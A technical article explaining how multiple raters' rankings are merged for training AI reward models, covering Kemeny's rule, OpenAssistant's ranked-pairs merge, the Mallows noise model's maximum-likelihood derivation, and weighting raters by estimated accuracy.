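# Kemeny aggregation of raters' rankings for training preference models, and what the Mallows model assumes about rater error

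## How raters' rankings become training data

Developers of AI language models rely on people to judge which of a model's answers are better, and those people disagree. When several raters rank the same answers, developers can use Kemeny's rule to combine the rankings into one. The rule picks the ranking that reverses the fewest of the raters' judgments about which of two answers is better. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed it in 1959, and it belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision.

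A rater is a person (or sometimes a second AI model) who ranks or compares answers. The developer trains a reward model, or preference model, to predict raters' judgements. It takes in a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single numerical score. A reward model that predicts the judgements well can score as many answers as the developer likes, whereas people can judge only a limited number. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

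### From a ranking to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a version of this procedure that later projects adopted. Contractors ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt by preference. Ranking made it faster to collect comparisons, because a ranking of k answers gives k(k−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36.

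Each pair becomes a training example with a winner and a loser. To get from such examples to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then looks for the parameters θ of the reward model that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

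$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\, E\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer of a pair and y_l the other one. A pair whose preferred answer leads by 2 contributes 0.13 to this sum. If the preferred answer trails by 2, the contribution is 2.13.

The 36 pairs from one ranking of nine answers are not independent evidence. OpenAI's researchers at first shuffled all pairs into one pool, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, since each of the k answers in a ranking could appear in k−1 separate updates. Processing all pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting and took less computation, because the model had to run on each answer only once.

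Rankings can also be used whole, without splitting them into pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a loss for whole rankings based on the Plackett–Luce model, in which a rater first chooses the best of all k answers, then the best of the remaining k−1, and so on. The early open models Starling 7B and 34B used this loss. With two answers, Plackett–Luce reduces to Bradley–Terry.

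### How many people judge the same answers

Rankings need to be aggregated only when at least two raters have judged the same answers to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and built a reward-model dataset of some 33,000 training prompts, but most comparisons had a single rater because of cost. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second rater would have reversed roughly one comparison in four. With one rater per prompt, the dataset never contains conflicting judgments of the same pair, and the reward model averages out the raters' differences as it fits many prompts at once.

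Raters now typically choose the better of two answers, and developers often convert rankings into pairs where rankings exist, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers the choices that users, rather than hired raters, make when a chat service shows them two answers side by side. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labelled some pairs and language models, guided by those labels, did the large-scale work. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of cases, so part of the disagreement in such data comes from individual raters changing their answers.

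When several raters do judge the same pair, developers rarely do more than take a vote. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label. Others discard contested pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' manual, recommends using three raters per pair at $2 to $5 per comparison, or a model as judge at a tenth of the price, and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. With three raters, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs are kept. Three raters judged every item in the *Omni-Reward* (2025) test set, and the researchers dropped the 15% on which preferences conflicted.

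Some datasets have more raters per item. MultiPref has four judgements for each of 10,461 pairs, but *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one of the four, drawn at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection", and kept the majority vote for evaluation. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses the share of raters who preferred each answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has 25 ratings per answer, which is far more than usual.

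For a single pair of answers, Kemeny's rule is the majority vote. It differs from majority voting only with three or more answers, when the majorities on different pairs can conflict. The rule needs only a count of the votes on each pair, not full rankings. A developer who followed the *Hitchhiker's Guide* and had three raters judge every pair among 4 to 8 answers would have these counts, but applying the guide's filter would delete the pairs on which the choice of rule could matter.

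### The OpenAssistant merge

One large public project collected several rankings of the same answers and merged them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, produced by more than 13,500 volunteers. Volunteers wrote prompts, wrote replies in the role of the assistant, and ranked others' replies to the same message.

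The project told its rankers to order replies by how well each followed the guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost", and to mark down replies that lacked proper warnings or buried the requested information. They were to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct one and above an incorrect one. They were not to judge replies by length or by their own beliefs. If a user had asked for an opinion and the reply gave one within the rules, the ranker's agreement or disagreement with it should not count.

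Instructions like these matter for the theory because a volunteer who follows them is estimating how well a reply meets a common standard, and an estimate, unlike a taste, can be mistaken. Yet Kilcher and colleagues say they used several rankers because of the "high variance in human preferences", which sounds more like differing tastes than error. The two descriptions call for different justifications for merging the rankings, and the project did not have to choose between them.

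To merge the rankings, the project used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. Suppose two rankers order three replies abc (a best, c worst) and a third orders them bac. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Count the votes on each pair. Here a beats c by 3 to 0, b beats c by 3 to 0, and a beats b by 2 to 1.
2. Sort the winning verdicts by strength, so that the two unanimous ones come before a over b.
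3. Go down the list and draw an arrow from winner to loser for each verdict, but skip any arrow that would close a cycle, such as a over b, b over c, c over a. In the example no cycle arises and all three arrows stay.
4. Find the reply that no arrow points to, write it down and remove it; then repeat with the rest. The result is abc.

The merged ranking was then split into pairs and used for training with the same loss, as in InstructGPT. The collection settings varied during the project, but those given in the paper required three rankings and allowed at most two replies to any message. Each merge therefore combined three raters' votes on a single pair, which amounted to taking a majority vote.

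### Kendall tau distance and Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule starts from a measure of how far apart two rankings are. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite order. It is 0 for identical rankings and k(k−1)/2 for a ranking and its reverse. Between abc and bca it is 2, because the rankings agree that b is above c and conflict over the other two pairs. Given the rankings τ₁, …, τₙ of n raters, Kemeny's rule returns the ranking σ with the smallest total distance,

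$$D(\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(\sigma, \tau_i).$$

Say that three raters rank abc and two rank bca. Three answers allow six orders:

| Order | Distance to abc | Distance to bca | Total (3 raters and 2 raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| bac | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| bca | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| acb | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| cab | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| cba | 3 | 1 | 11 |

Kemeny's rule returns the order abc. Raters prefer a to b by 3 to 2, a to c by 3 to 2, and b to c by 5 to 0, so abc disagrees with two votes on the first pair, two on the second, and none on the third, for a total of four. No order can have a lower total, because abc matches the majority on every pair.

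The choice of a as winner is open to dispute, since b comes first or second on every ballot and a comes last on two. Borda's rule, which adds up each answer's pairwise votes, puts b ahead of a by seven votes to six. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, remark in passing that the Borda and Kemeny winners always coincide when there are three alternatives, but these five raters' rankings are a counterexample.

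### Is ranked pairs a stand-in for Kemeny's rule?

OpenAssistant's method and Kemeny's rule both build a ranking from pairwise majorities, but Elkind and Shah's proof that "Tideman's rule" is a 2-approximation of Kemeny's doesn't apply to OpenAssistant's merge. Tideman devised more than one rule, and Elkind and Shah note in a footnote that the one they mean is not ranked pairs. Their rule gives each alternative a penalty equal to the sum of the margins by which others beat it, and elects the alternative with the smallest penalty. The theorem guarantees only that the best ranking with this winner on top has at most twice the total distance of the Kemeny ranking. It doesn't say how to order the remaining answers.

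Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-orderings*, connected Kemeny's rule to ranked pairs. Unless the majorities form a consistent order, any ranking overrules some of them. The paper's method raises the margin of each overruled majority to a power p, adds up the results and chooses the ranking with the smallest sum. With p = 1 this is Kemeny's rule. For every sufficiently large p it is ranked pairs, because the largest margin then outweighs all the smaller ones together. Kemeny's rule will overrule one strong majority to preserve several weaker ones whose margins add up to more, but ranked pairs will not.

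The theorem on ranked pairs assumes that all margins are different and none is zero. Three raters can produce only margins of 1 and 3, so if they rank three or more answers, some margins must be equal and the theorem does not apply, but small cases are easy to check directly. If the majorities contain no cycle, ranked pairs and Kemeny aggregation both return the majority order. With three raters and three answers, a cycle can arise only when all three margins are 1, and then ranked pairs returns one of several tied Kemeny rankings.

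Once there are four or more answers, Kemeny aggregation and ranked pairs can produce different rankings. For example, if three raters rank the answers bcda, cdab and abcd, the Kemeny ranking is bcda, with a total distance of 6. Ranked pairs first places c above d, which is unanimous, but the other five pairwise majorities all have a margin of 1. If the tie-break takes a over b and b over c first, the result is abcd, with a total distance of 7. The total distance is only 1 greater, but answer a moves from last place to first.

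### Computing the ranking, and what it leaves out

Developers have little reason to use a substitute for the Kemeny ranking to save computing time. Finding this ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of answers. This is a serious obstacle for a search engine that merges long lists, but raters rank short ones. Four answers have 24 possible orders, and nine, the most that an InstructGPT contractor saw at once, have 362,880. Checking the 36 pairs in each order of nine answers against a table of votes takes about 13 million additions, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

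A more practical concern is that the merged ranking doesn't record how much the raters agreed. In the five-rater example, all five preferred b to c, but they were almost evenly split between a and b. Once a developer splits the merged ranking abc into pairs, a over b and b over c get equal weight in the loss. Five raters who all ranked abc would have produced the same training data.

If a and b are considered on their own, the score lead of a over b that best fits the five raw votes under the Bradley–Terry loss is log(3/2), about 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a rater prefers a. After merging, the only label is "a over b", and the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so no finite lead is best. How far apart the scores end up then depends on other prompts and the details of training. Kilcher and colleagues had an optional penalty to keep the predicted scores from drifting too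 far apart.

The statistical argument for the Kemeny ranking assumes that a true ranking exists and that every rater perceives it with error. If the raters err independently and equally often, and each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less probable by the same factor (the Mallows model), the Kemeny ranking is the maximum-likelihood estimate. That is, it is the ranking that, if true, would make the observed rankings most probable. Elkind and Shah trace the idea to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century.

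The axiomatic defence of Kemeny's rule does not assume that a true ranking exists. Its axiom is that when one order agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule should return that order. Kemeny's rule always does, but so do ranked pairs and all the other rules in Aazami and Bray's family, so this axiom alone cannot single out Kemeny's rule. The statistical argument can single it out, provided that raters err in the way the argument assumes.

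## Why Kemeny's rule gives the most likely ranking under Mallows noise

The statistical argument for Kemeny's rule is older than the rule itself. In 1785 Condorcet treated a vote as evidence about which alternative is in fact better, and proved the result now known as the jury theorem. If one of two alternatives is correct and every voter independently picks it with the same probability p, above one half, then the chance that the majority picks it approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This supports using a majority vote when raters compare a single pair of answers.

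For three or more alternatives, Condorcet assumed that a true ranking exists and that each voter judges every pair separately, getting each one right with probability p. To recover the ranking, he proposed to take the majority verdict on each pair and, if the verdicts formed a cycle, to "successively delete the comparisons that have the least plurality". This works with three alternatives, because deleting the weakest verdict in a cycle leaves a ranking.

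Condorcet's method of deleting the weakest majority preferences can fail with four alternatives, as an example in the lecture *The Epistemic Approach* (Procaccia, 2021) shows. Of 25 voters, 18 prefer c to d, 17 prefer a to d, 16 prefer b to c, 15 prefer a to c, 14 prefer d to b and 13 prefer b to a. Deleting the weakest majority preference, b over a, leaves a cycle of b over c, c over d and d over b. Deleting d over b as well breaks the cycle, but then nothing determines whether a or b ranks first. Isaac Todhunter, a nineteenth-century mathematician, wrote of Condorcet's text that its "obscurity and self-contradiction are without any parallel". If "delete" is read as "reverse", the method gives abcd, which agrees with 89 of the 150 pairwise votes, while bacd agrees with 90.

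The modern result combines two ideas from the 1950s. Colin Mallows published a model of noisy rankings in 1957. Kemeny (1959) proposed the rule in *Mathematics without Numbers*, without basing it on a noise model. Kemeny started from a list of conditions that a distance between rankings should meet, and only one distance meets them all. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, count five conditions and show that one is redundant.

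In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), the economist H. Peyton Young interpreted Condorcet's problem as one of maximum likelihood, and the solution is the Kemeny ranking. Young also defended Kemeny's rule with axioms.

### From judgements of pairs to the Mallows model

Let σ be the true ranking of k answers. A rater judges all K = k(k−1)/2 pairs, each correctly with probability p and independently of the others. The rater discards all the judgements and starts again whenever they contain a cycle, then reports the ranking given by the first set without one. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, credits this construction to Babington Smith, who gave every pair its own probability. Mallows simplified it, and the best-known version uses the same probability for every pair.

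A ranking τ at Kendall tau distance d from the truth has d pairs wrong and K − d right, so the chance of producing it in a single attempt is

$$p^{K-d}(1-p)^{d} = p^{K}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}.$$

The factor p^K is the same for every ranking. Only the second factor distinguishes one ranking from another, and with φ = (1−p)/p it is φ^d. Rescaling so that the probabilities of all rankings add up to 1 gives the Mallows model:

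$$P(\tau \mid \sigma) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\tau)}}{Z_k(\varphi)}, \qquad Z_k(\varphi) = \sum_{\tau} \varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\tau)}.$$

When p = 0.6, φ is 2/3, so each additional reversed pair makes a ranking one third less probable. Raters make no mistakes when φ = 0, and all rankings are equally probable when φ = 1.

With two answers, the probability of an inversion is φ/(1+φ), or 40% when φ is 2/3. φ is easy to mistake for that probability, and *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) describes its version of the parameter that way. Marden warns that p is also easy to misread. It is the chance of judging a pair correctly when a rater compares only those two answers, which may differ from the chance that the pair is in the correct order in the finished ranking.

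Discarding cycles makes a rater less likely to misorder answers that are far apart in the true order than neighbouring ones, even though each separate judgement is equally likely to be wrong. With three answers, true order abc and p = 0.6, a rater discards 24% of attempts. In the remaining rankings, a is above b 60% of the time, as is b above c, but a is above c 66% of the time. With nine answers and the same p, the best answer is above the worst in 92% of rankings.

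Nobody ranks answers this way. A rater with nine answers and p = 0.6 would need about 67,000 attempts, on average, to make all 36 pairwise judgements without a cycle. The procedure explains where the formula comes from, but the formula should be judged by how accurately it describes how often raters produce each ranking.

### The derivation

The proof depends on one fact about the constant Z: it involves φ and the number of answers but not the true ranking. With three answers, one ranking lies at distance 0 from abc, two at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3, so

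$$Z_3(\varphi) = 1 + 2\varphi + 2\varphi^2 + \varphi^3 = (1+\varphi)(1+\varphi+\varphi^2).$$

Counting from bca instead of abc gives the same numbers, because renaming the answers can turn any true ranking into any other without changing the distances between rankings. This property is called right-invariance, and *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) gives it as the reason the constant depends only on φ. It is also one of Kemeny's conditions, under the name neutrality.

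The product form holds for any number of answers. We can build any ranking by inserting the answers one at a time in their true order, from best to worst. The second answer goes either below the first, which reverses no pairs, or above it, which reverses one, so it contributes the factor 1 + φ. The third can go above none, one or two of the answers already placed, reversing that many pairs, so it contributes 1 + φ + φ². The last of the k answers contributes 1 + φ + … + φ^(k−1).

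Now let n raters report the rankings τ₁, …, τₙ. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Write down the probability of one rater's ranking if σ is true:

$$P(\tau_i \mid \sigma) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\tau_i)}}{Z_k(\varphi)}.$$

2. Multiply over the raters to get the probability of all their rankings together:

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n \mid \sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\tau_i)}}{Z_k(\varphi)}.$$

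3. Add up the exponents. Their sum is the total distance D(σ) from the definition of Kemeny's rule:

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n \mid \sigma) = \frac{\varphi^{\,D(\sigma)}}{Z_k(\varphi)^{n}}.$$

4. Compare candidates for σ. The denominator is the same for all of them, and since φ lies between 0 and 1, the numerator is largest where D(σ) is smallest.

The ranking that makes the data most probable is therefore the one with the smallest total distance. If several rankings tie for the smallest total, they are equally likely.

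A developer does not need to know how accurate the raters are to find the most likely ranking, because a ranking with a smaller total distance is more likely at every φ strictly between 0 and 1. The value of φ affects only how much more likely it is.

A developer who also wants to know φ can estimate it after finding the Kemeny ranking. The estimate is the value of φ at which the model's expected distance equals the raters' average distance from the Kemeny ranking. It depends only on the smallest total distance and the numbers of raters and answers, so it is the same for every tied Kemeny ranking, as *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) proves.

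The estimate tends to make raters look more accurate than they are. In *Mallows Ranking Models*, Tang (2018) proves that the estimate of θ = −log φ, which is larger for more accurate raters, is too high on average for any number of raters. This is partly because the Kemeny ranking is by construction at least as close to the observed rankings as the true ranking is, so the estimate misses some of the raters' error.

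### Thirteen raters

A small table in Young's paper illustrates the argument. Thirteen voters prefer a to b by 8 to 5, b to c by 11 to 2, and c to a by 7 to 6, so the majorities form a cycle. Six voters ranking abc, five ranking bca and two ranking cab would produce these counts.

Young's calculation uses only the counts, and it treats the 39 pairwise votes as independent judgements, with no restarting after a cycle. If abc is the true ranking, the probability of the table is

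$$\binom{13}{8}p^{8}(1-p)^{5}\cdot\binom{13}{11}p^{11}(1-p)^{2}\cdot\binom{13}{6}p^{6}(1-p)^{7}.$$

The binomial coefficients count the ways to choose, for example, which 8 of the 13 voters preferred a to b, and they are the same whichever ranking is true. The remaining factor is p²⁵(1−p)¹⁴ for abc, which agrees with 25 of the votes and disagrees with 14, and p²³(1−p)¹⁶ for bca. The most likely ranking is again the one with the fewest disagreements, so Condorcet's model of separate judgements and the Mallows model of whole rankings give the same order.

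To calculate each ranking's probability from its likelihood, we need a prior, which is the ranking's probability before anyone votes. With a uniform prior, all six orders start out equally probable, and the probability of each after the votes (the posterior) is proportional to φ^D.

| True ranking | Votes it agrees with | Total distance | Posterior at p = 0.6 | Posterior at p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
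| abc | 25 | 14 | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| bca | 23 | 16 | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| bac | 22 | 17 | 16.3% | 20.3% |
| cab | 17 | 22 | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| acb | 16 | 23 | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| cba | 14 | 25 | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The most likely ranking may still be wrong. At p = 0.6, abc is only (3/2)² = 2.25 times as likely as bca, and there is a 45% chance that abc has at least one pair in the wrong order. The table also gives the probability that each pair is in the right order, which is 96% for b above c but only 59% for a above b. Answer a is better than c with 73% probability, even though seven of the thirteen raters preferred c to a. The votes on the other two pairs outweigh that narrow majority, because they make it almost certain that b is better than c and probable that a is better than b.

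### The answer most likely to be best

Sometimes only the top answer matters. In *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, Procaccia, Reddi and Shah use the example of EteRNA, a game in which thousands of players propose RNA molecules and vote on which few a laboratory should synthesise. The biochemists want one good design and don't need an accurate ranking of the bad ones.

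The first answer in the Kemeny ranking may not be the one most likely to be best. The probability that a is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that begin with a. In the example those are abc and acb, and at p = 0.6 they add up to 56%, against 41% for the two that begin with b. At p = 0.55, a has 43% and b has 45%. The ranking abc is still the most likely of the six, but the next two both begin with b. b overtakes a when p falls to about 0.56.

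Borda's rule also picks b, which has 16 pairwise votes to 14 for a and 9 for c. Young found that Borda's winner is generally the answer most likely to be best when raters are only slightly better than chance. When φ = 1 − ε for a very small ε, φ^D is close to 1 − εD, so the answer most likely to be best is the one for which the total distances of the rankings that begin with it have the smallest sum. In the example, the sums are 14 + 23 = 37 for a, 16 + 17 = 33 for b, and 22 + 25 = 47 for c. Among all the rankings that begin with a given answer, every pair of the other answers appears equally often in each order, so those pairs add the same amount to every sum. The sums therefore differ only because of the votes against the answer ranked first, and Borda's winner has the fewest votes against it.

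Procaccia and colleagues extend the result to choosing several answers. When noise is high, the best method for naming the top j answers in the correct order is Borda's rule if j = 1 and Kemeny's rule if j is the total number of answers. For values of j in between, a sequence of other rules is best.

Reward-model training uses each pair of answers, so it doesn't exactly fit either the aim of finding the top answer or that of getting the whole ranking right. In the example, the more likely order of every pair agrees with abc until p falls to about 0.54. Below that, b is probably better than a, and a developer who wants as many correct pairs as possible should train on bac.

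InstructGPT's contractors were probably well outside this range. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, and two raters agree on a pair if both are right or both are wrong. If all their disagreements came from independent errors at a single rate, then p² + (1−p)² = 0.73, where p is the probability that a rater orders a pair correctly, so p would be about 0.84.

### How many raters it takes

Kemeny's rule finds the most likely ranking given the data, but a developer who pays for ratings would rather know how often that ranking will be right. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) prove in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* that under the Mallows model, if Kemeny's rule breaks ties at random, no other rule needs fewer raters to have a given chance of finding the true ranking.

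Caragiannis and colleagues want a guarantee that holds whichever ranking is true, and they prove that under Mallows noise no rule has a higher worst-case accuracy than Kemeny's. Being a maximum likelihood rule is not enough to ensure this, and they give a different noise model in which it fails. Their proof has two parts. First, for any set of observed rankings, Kemeny's rule returns a ranking that makes them as probable as possible, so no other rule can be right more often on average over all the possible true rankings. Second, Kemeny's rule is equally accurate whichever ranking is true. Another rule can therefore be more accurate for some true rankings only by being less accurate for others.

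For a fixed p, the number of raters needed to recover the true ranking of k answers with probability at least 1 − ε grows in proportion to log(k/ε), so doubling the number of answers adds roughly a constant number of raters. No rule can improve on this rate. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every rule that returns the majority order when one exists matches it, including Copeland's rule and ranked pairs, the rule OpenAssistant used. Under Mallows noise, Kemeny's rule can therefore reduce the number of raters needed by at most a constant factor compared with ranked pairs.

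Rules that ignore the pairwise votes can do far worse. Plurality orders the answers by how many raters put each one first, and the number of raters it needs grows exponentially with the number of answers. With nine answers and p = 0.84, only about one ranking in 136,000 has the eighth-best answer on top, so first-place counts give almost no evidence for placing the eighth above the ninth. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a number of raters proportional to k² log(k/ε) is enough for Borda's rule, but they don't show that it ever needs that many.

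Tang's bounds on the chance that the Kemeny ranking is wrong show more clearly how much the raters' accuracy matters. The upper and lower bounds shrink at the same exponential rate, with each additional rater contributing a factor of 2√(p(1−p)). This factor is 0.73 at p = 0.84, so two or three more raters halve the upper bound. At p = 0.6 the factor is 0.98, and halving the upper bound takes 34 more raters.

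Under the Mallows model, with three answers and p = 0.84, one rater gives the true ranking 68% of the time, and the merged ranking is right 86% of the time with three raters and more than 95% with seven. With p = 0.6, one rater is right 28% of the time and three raters together only 35%, and it takes a little over 90 raters to reach 95%. Three rankings per prompt, as in OpenAssistant, are therefore worth merging if the raters are good. If the raters are poor, the merged ranking will usually be wrong, even though it is still the most likely one.

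### What the proof assumes

The derivation needs five assumptions, and each does its work at an identifiable step.

1. A true ranking exists. Step 1 gives the probability of a rater's ranking if σ is true, which has no meaning unless some σ could be. An order is also a stronger requirement than a fact of the matter about each pair. Elkind and Shah study voting where the correct comparisons may themselves run in a cycle.

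2. Raters err independently of one another. Step 2 multiplies their probabilities, which is legitimate only if one rater's mistakes carry no information about another's. Young called this "a significant assumption".

3. All raters have the same φ. Step 3 adds the distances in one exponent, and it can do so only because the base is the same for everyone. With unequal raters the exponents would need weights.

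4. The chance p of judging a pair correctly exceeds one half. Step 4 relies on φ being less than 1. At p = 0.5 all rankings are equally likely, and below it the most likely ranking is the Kemeny ranking turned upside down.

5. Errors depend only on the order of the answers. Step 1 applies the same factor φ to every reversed pair, whether the two answers are almost equally good or one is excellent and the other useless. The factor also doesn't depend on which other pairs the rater has reversed.

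With enough raters, Kemeny's rule doesn't need the probability of a ranking to fall exponentially with its distance from the truth, as the Mallows model assumes. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the rule finds the true ranking, as the number of raters goes to infinity, whenever rankings further from the truth in Kendall tau distance are less probable. This result helps little with three raters, because the exact form of the noise then determines which of several plausible rankings is the most likely.

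Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, object to the fifth assumption. Under the Kendall tau distance, swapping the top two results of a web search is as probable as swapping the 91st and 92nd. When they used data to select from a family of other distances, they got different ones for American college football and basketball, because low-ranked teams beat high-ranked ones more often in football.

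The fifth assumption also fits poorly with the next stage of training, where the Bradley–Terry model makes the chance of error depend on the gap between the two answers' scores. Marden describes a second model, also proposed by Mallows, that follows this principle. The scores are equally spaced along the true ranking, each pairwise judgement follows Bradley–Terry, and the rater again starts over after a cycle. The same four steps then show that the likelihood is highest when the answers are ordered by their total pairwise votes, so the most likely ranking is Borda's rather than Kemeny's. For the thirteen raters, that ranking is bac.

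## When error rates differ between raters and between pairs of answers

The Mallows model has one error parameter, φ, which it applies to every rater and every pair of answers. But a pharmacist misjudges fewer answers about drug doses than a student does, and both find it easier to reject an answer that recommends a lethal dose than to choose between two sound ones. Allowing for differences between raters keeps Kemeny's rule but weights the raters, whereas allowing for differences between pairs can lead to a different rule.

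### Weighting raters by skill

Give each rater i a separate parameter φᵢ = (1−pᵢ)/pᵢ and keep the other assumptions. If σ is the true ranking, the probability of all the reported rankings is now

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n \mid \sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\varphi_i^{\,d(\sigma,\tau_i)}}{Z_k(\varphi_i)}.$$

The constants Z differ between raters, but none of them depends on σ, so they still drop out of any comparison between candidates for σ. The distances no longer add up in one exponent, because the bases differ. Taking logarithms gets round this:

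$$\ln P = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d(\sigma,\tau_i) + \text{constant}, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{1}{\varphi_i} = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Weighted Kemeny returns the most likely ranking, which is the one with the smallest weighted total distance. Only the ratios between the weights matter. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon, in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, credit the two-alternative version to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

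Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, proves a general form of the result for any kind of verdict whose probability falls exponentially with its distance from the truth. The proof requires the normalizing constant to be the same whichever verdict is true. Rankings meet this condition, but scores on a bounded scale don't. For such scores, the same method gives the median, an estimate of the truth that is heavily biased towards the middle of the scale.

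| Chance p of ordering a pair correctly | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

Suppose that an expert with p = 0.9 prefers answer a to answer b, and four novices with p = 0.6 all prefer b. Kemeny's rule returns ba, by four votes to one. The expert's weight is 2.20 and each novice's is 0.41, for a novice total of 1.62, so weighted Kemeny returns ab. If both orders were equally probable beforehand, the probability that a is better is still only 64%.

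Giving these five people equal votes makes the panel less accurate than its best member. Over many pairs, the expert alone is right 90% of the time, and the majority of the five only 79%. Six novices would all have to agree to outweigh the expert.

The weighted Kemeny ranking also matches the expert's in longer rankings, whatever the novices report. Each pair on which a candidate ranking differs from the expert's adds 2.20 to the weighted disagreement with the expert and removes at most 1.62 from the weighted disagreement with the novices. A weighted rule can therefore overrule a consistent majority, which violates the majority axiom.

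With only three raters, weights often don't change the result. They reverse a majority on a pair only if one rater's odds of being right, p/(1−p), exceed the product of the other two raters' odds. This is true for raters with p = 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 (9 against 5.4), but not for raters with p = 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75 (5.7 against 12). Weights can still matter when the majorities form a cycle. If three raters report abc, bca and cab, their rankings tie under plain Kemeny, and weighted Kemeny returns the one from the most accurate rater.

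### Estimating skill without an answer key

To use weighted Kemeny, a developer has to know how accurate each rater is. *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021) warns that ignoring differences in rankers' quality can lead to "seriously misleading results". It also mentions a 2007 method that learns rankers' weights from external data. A developer could similarly estimate raters' weights by including some comparisons with known answers, but many prompts have no answer key.

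Skill also affects how often raters agree with one another. If two raters err independently, the share A₁₂ of pairs on which they agree satisfies

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1).$$

Three raters give three such equations with three unknowns. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 58% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 also on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 52%. The left-hand sides are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and the solution is p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = p₃ = 0.6. We can therefore identify rater 1 as the expert from the agreement rates alone, without checking any answers.

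Agreement between two raters is not enough to estimate each rater's accuracy. An agreement rate of 58% fits an expert at 0.9 and a novice at 0.6, but it also fits two raters at 0.7. With three raters, accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, so the developer has to assume that raters are right more often than not. The raters must also have judged many of the same pairs. Measuring the novices' 52% agreement with a standard error of one percentage point requires about 2,500 pairs that both novices judged. A dataset like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons had one rater, contains few pairs judged by the same two raters.

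The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method for larger groups of raters in 1979, for clinicians assessing the same patients. It alternates between estimating the truth about each case from the current error rates and updating the error rates from those estimates. The method can be adapted to rankings in a simple way.

1. Give all raters equal weight and find the Kemeny ranking for each prompt.
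2. For each rater, average the distance to these Kemeny rankings over all the prompts, and find the φᵢ at which the Mallows model predicts that average.
3. Set each rater's weight to ln(1/φᵢ) and find the weighted Kemeny rankings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

No step makes the observed rankings less probable, so the procedure converges, but it can converge on the wrong estimates. With the same expert and four novices, two answers per prompt and a very large number of prompts, the expert agrees with the majority on 79% of pairs and each novice on 70%, partly because the novice's own vote counts toward the majority. The new weights are 1.33 for the expert and 0.86 for each novice. Three novices still outweigh the expert and the fourth novice, by 2.58 to 2.19, so every weighted verdict is the same as the majority verdict. The procedure stops there, estimating the expert's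 accuracy at 79% and each novice's at 70%, when the true values are 90% and 60%.

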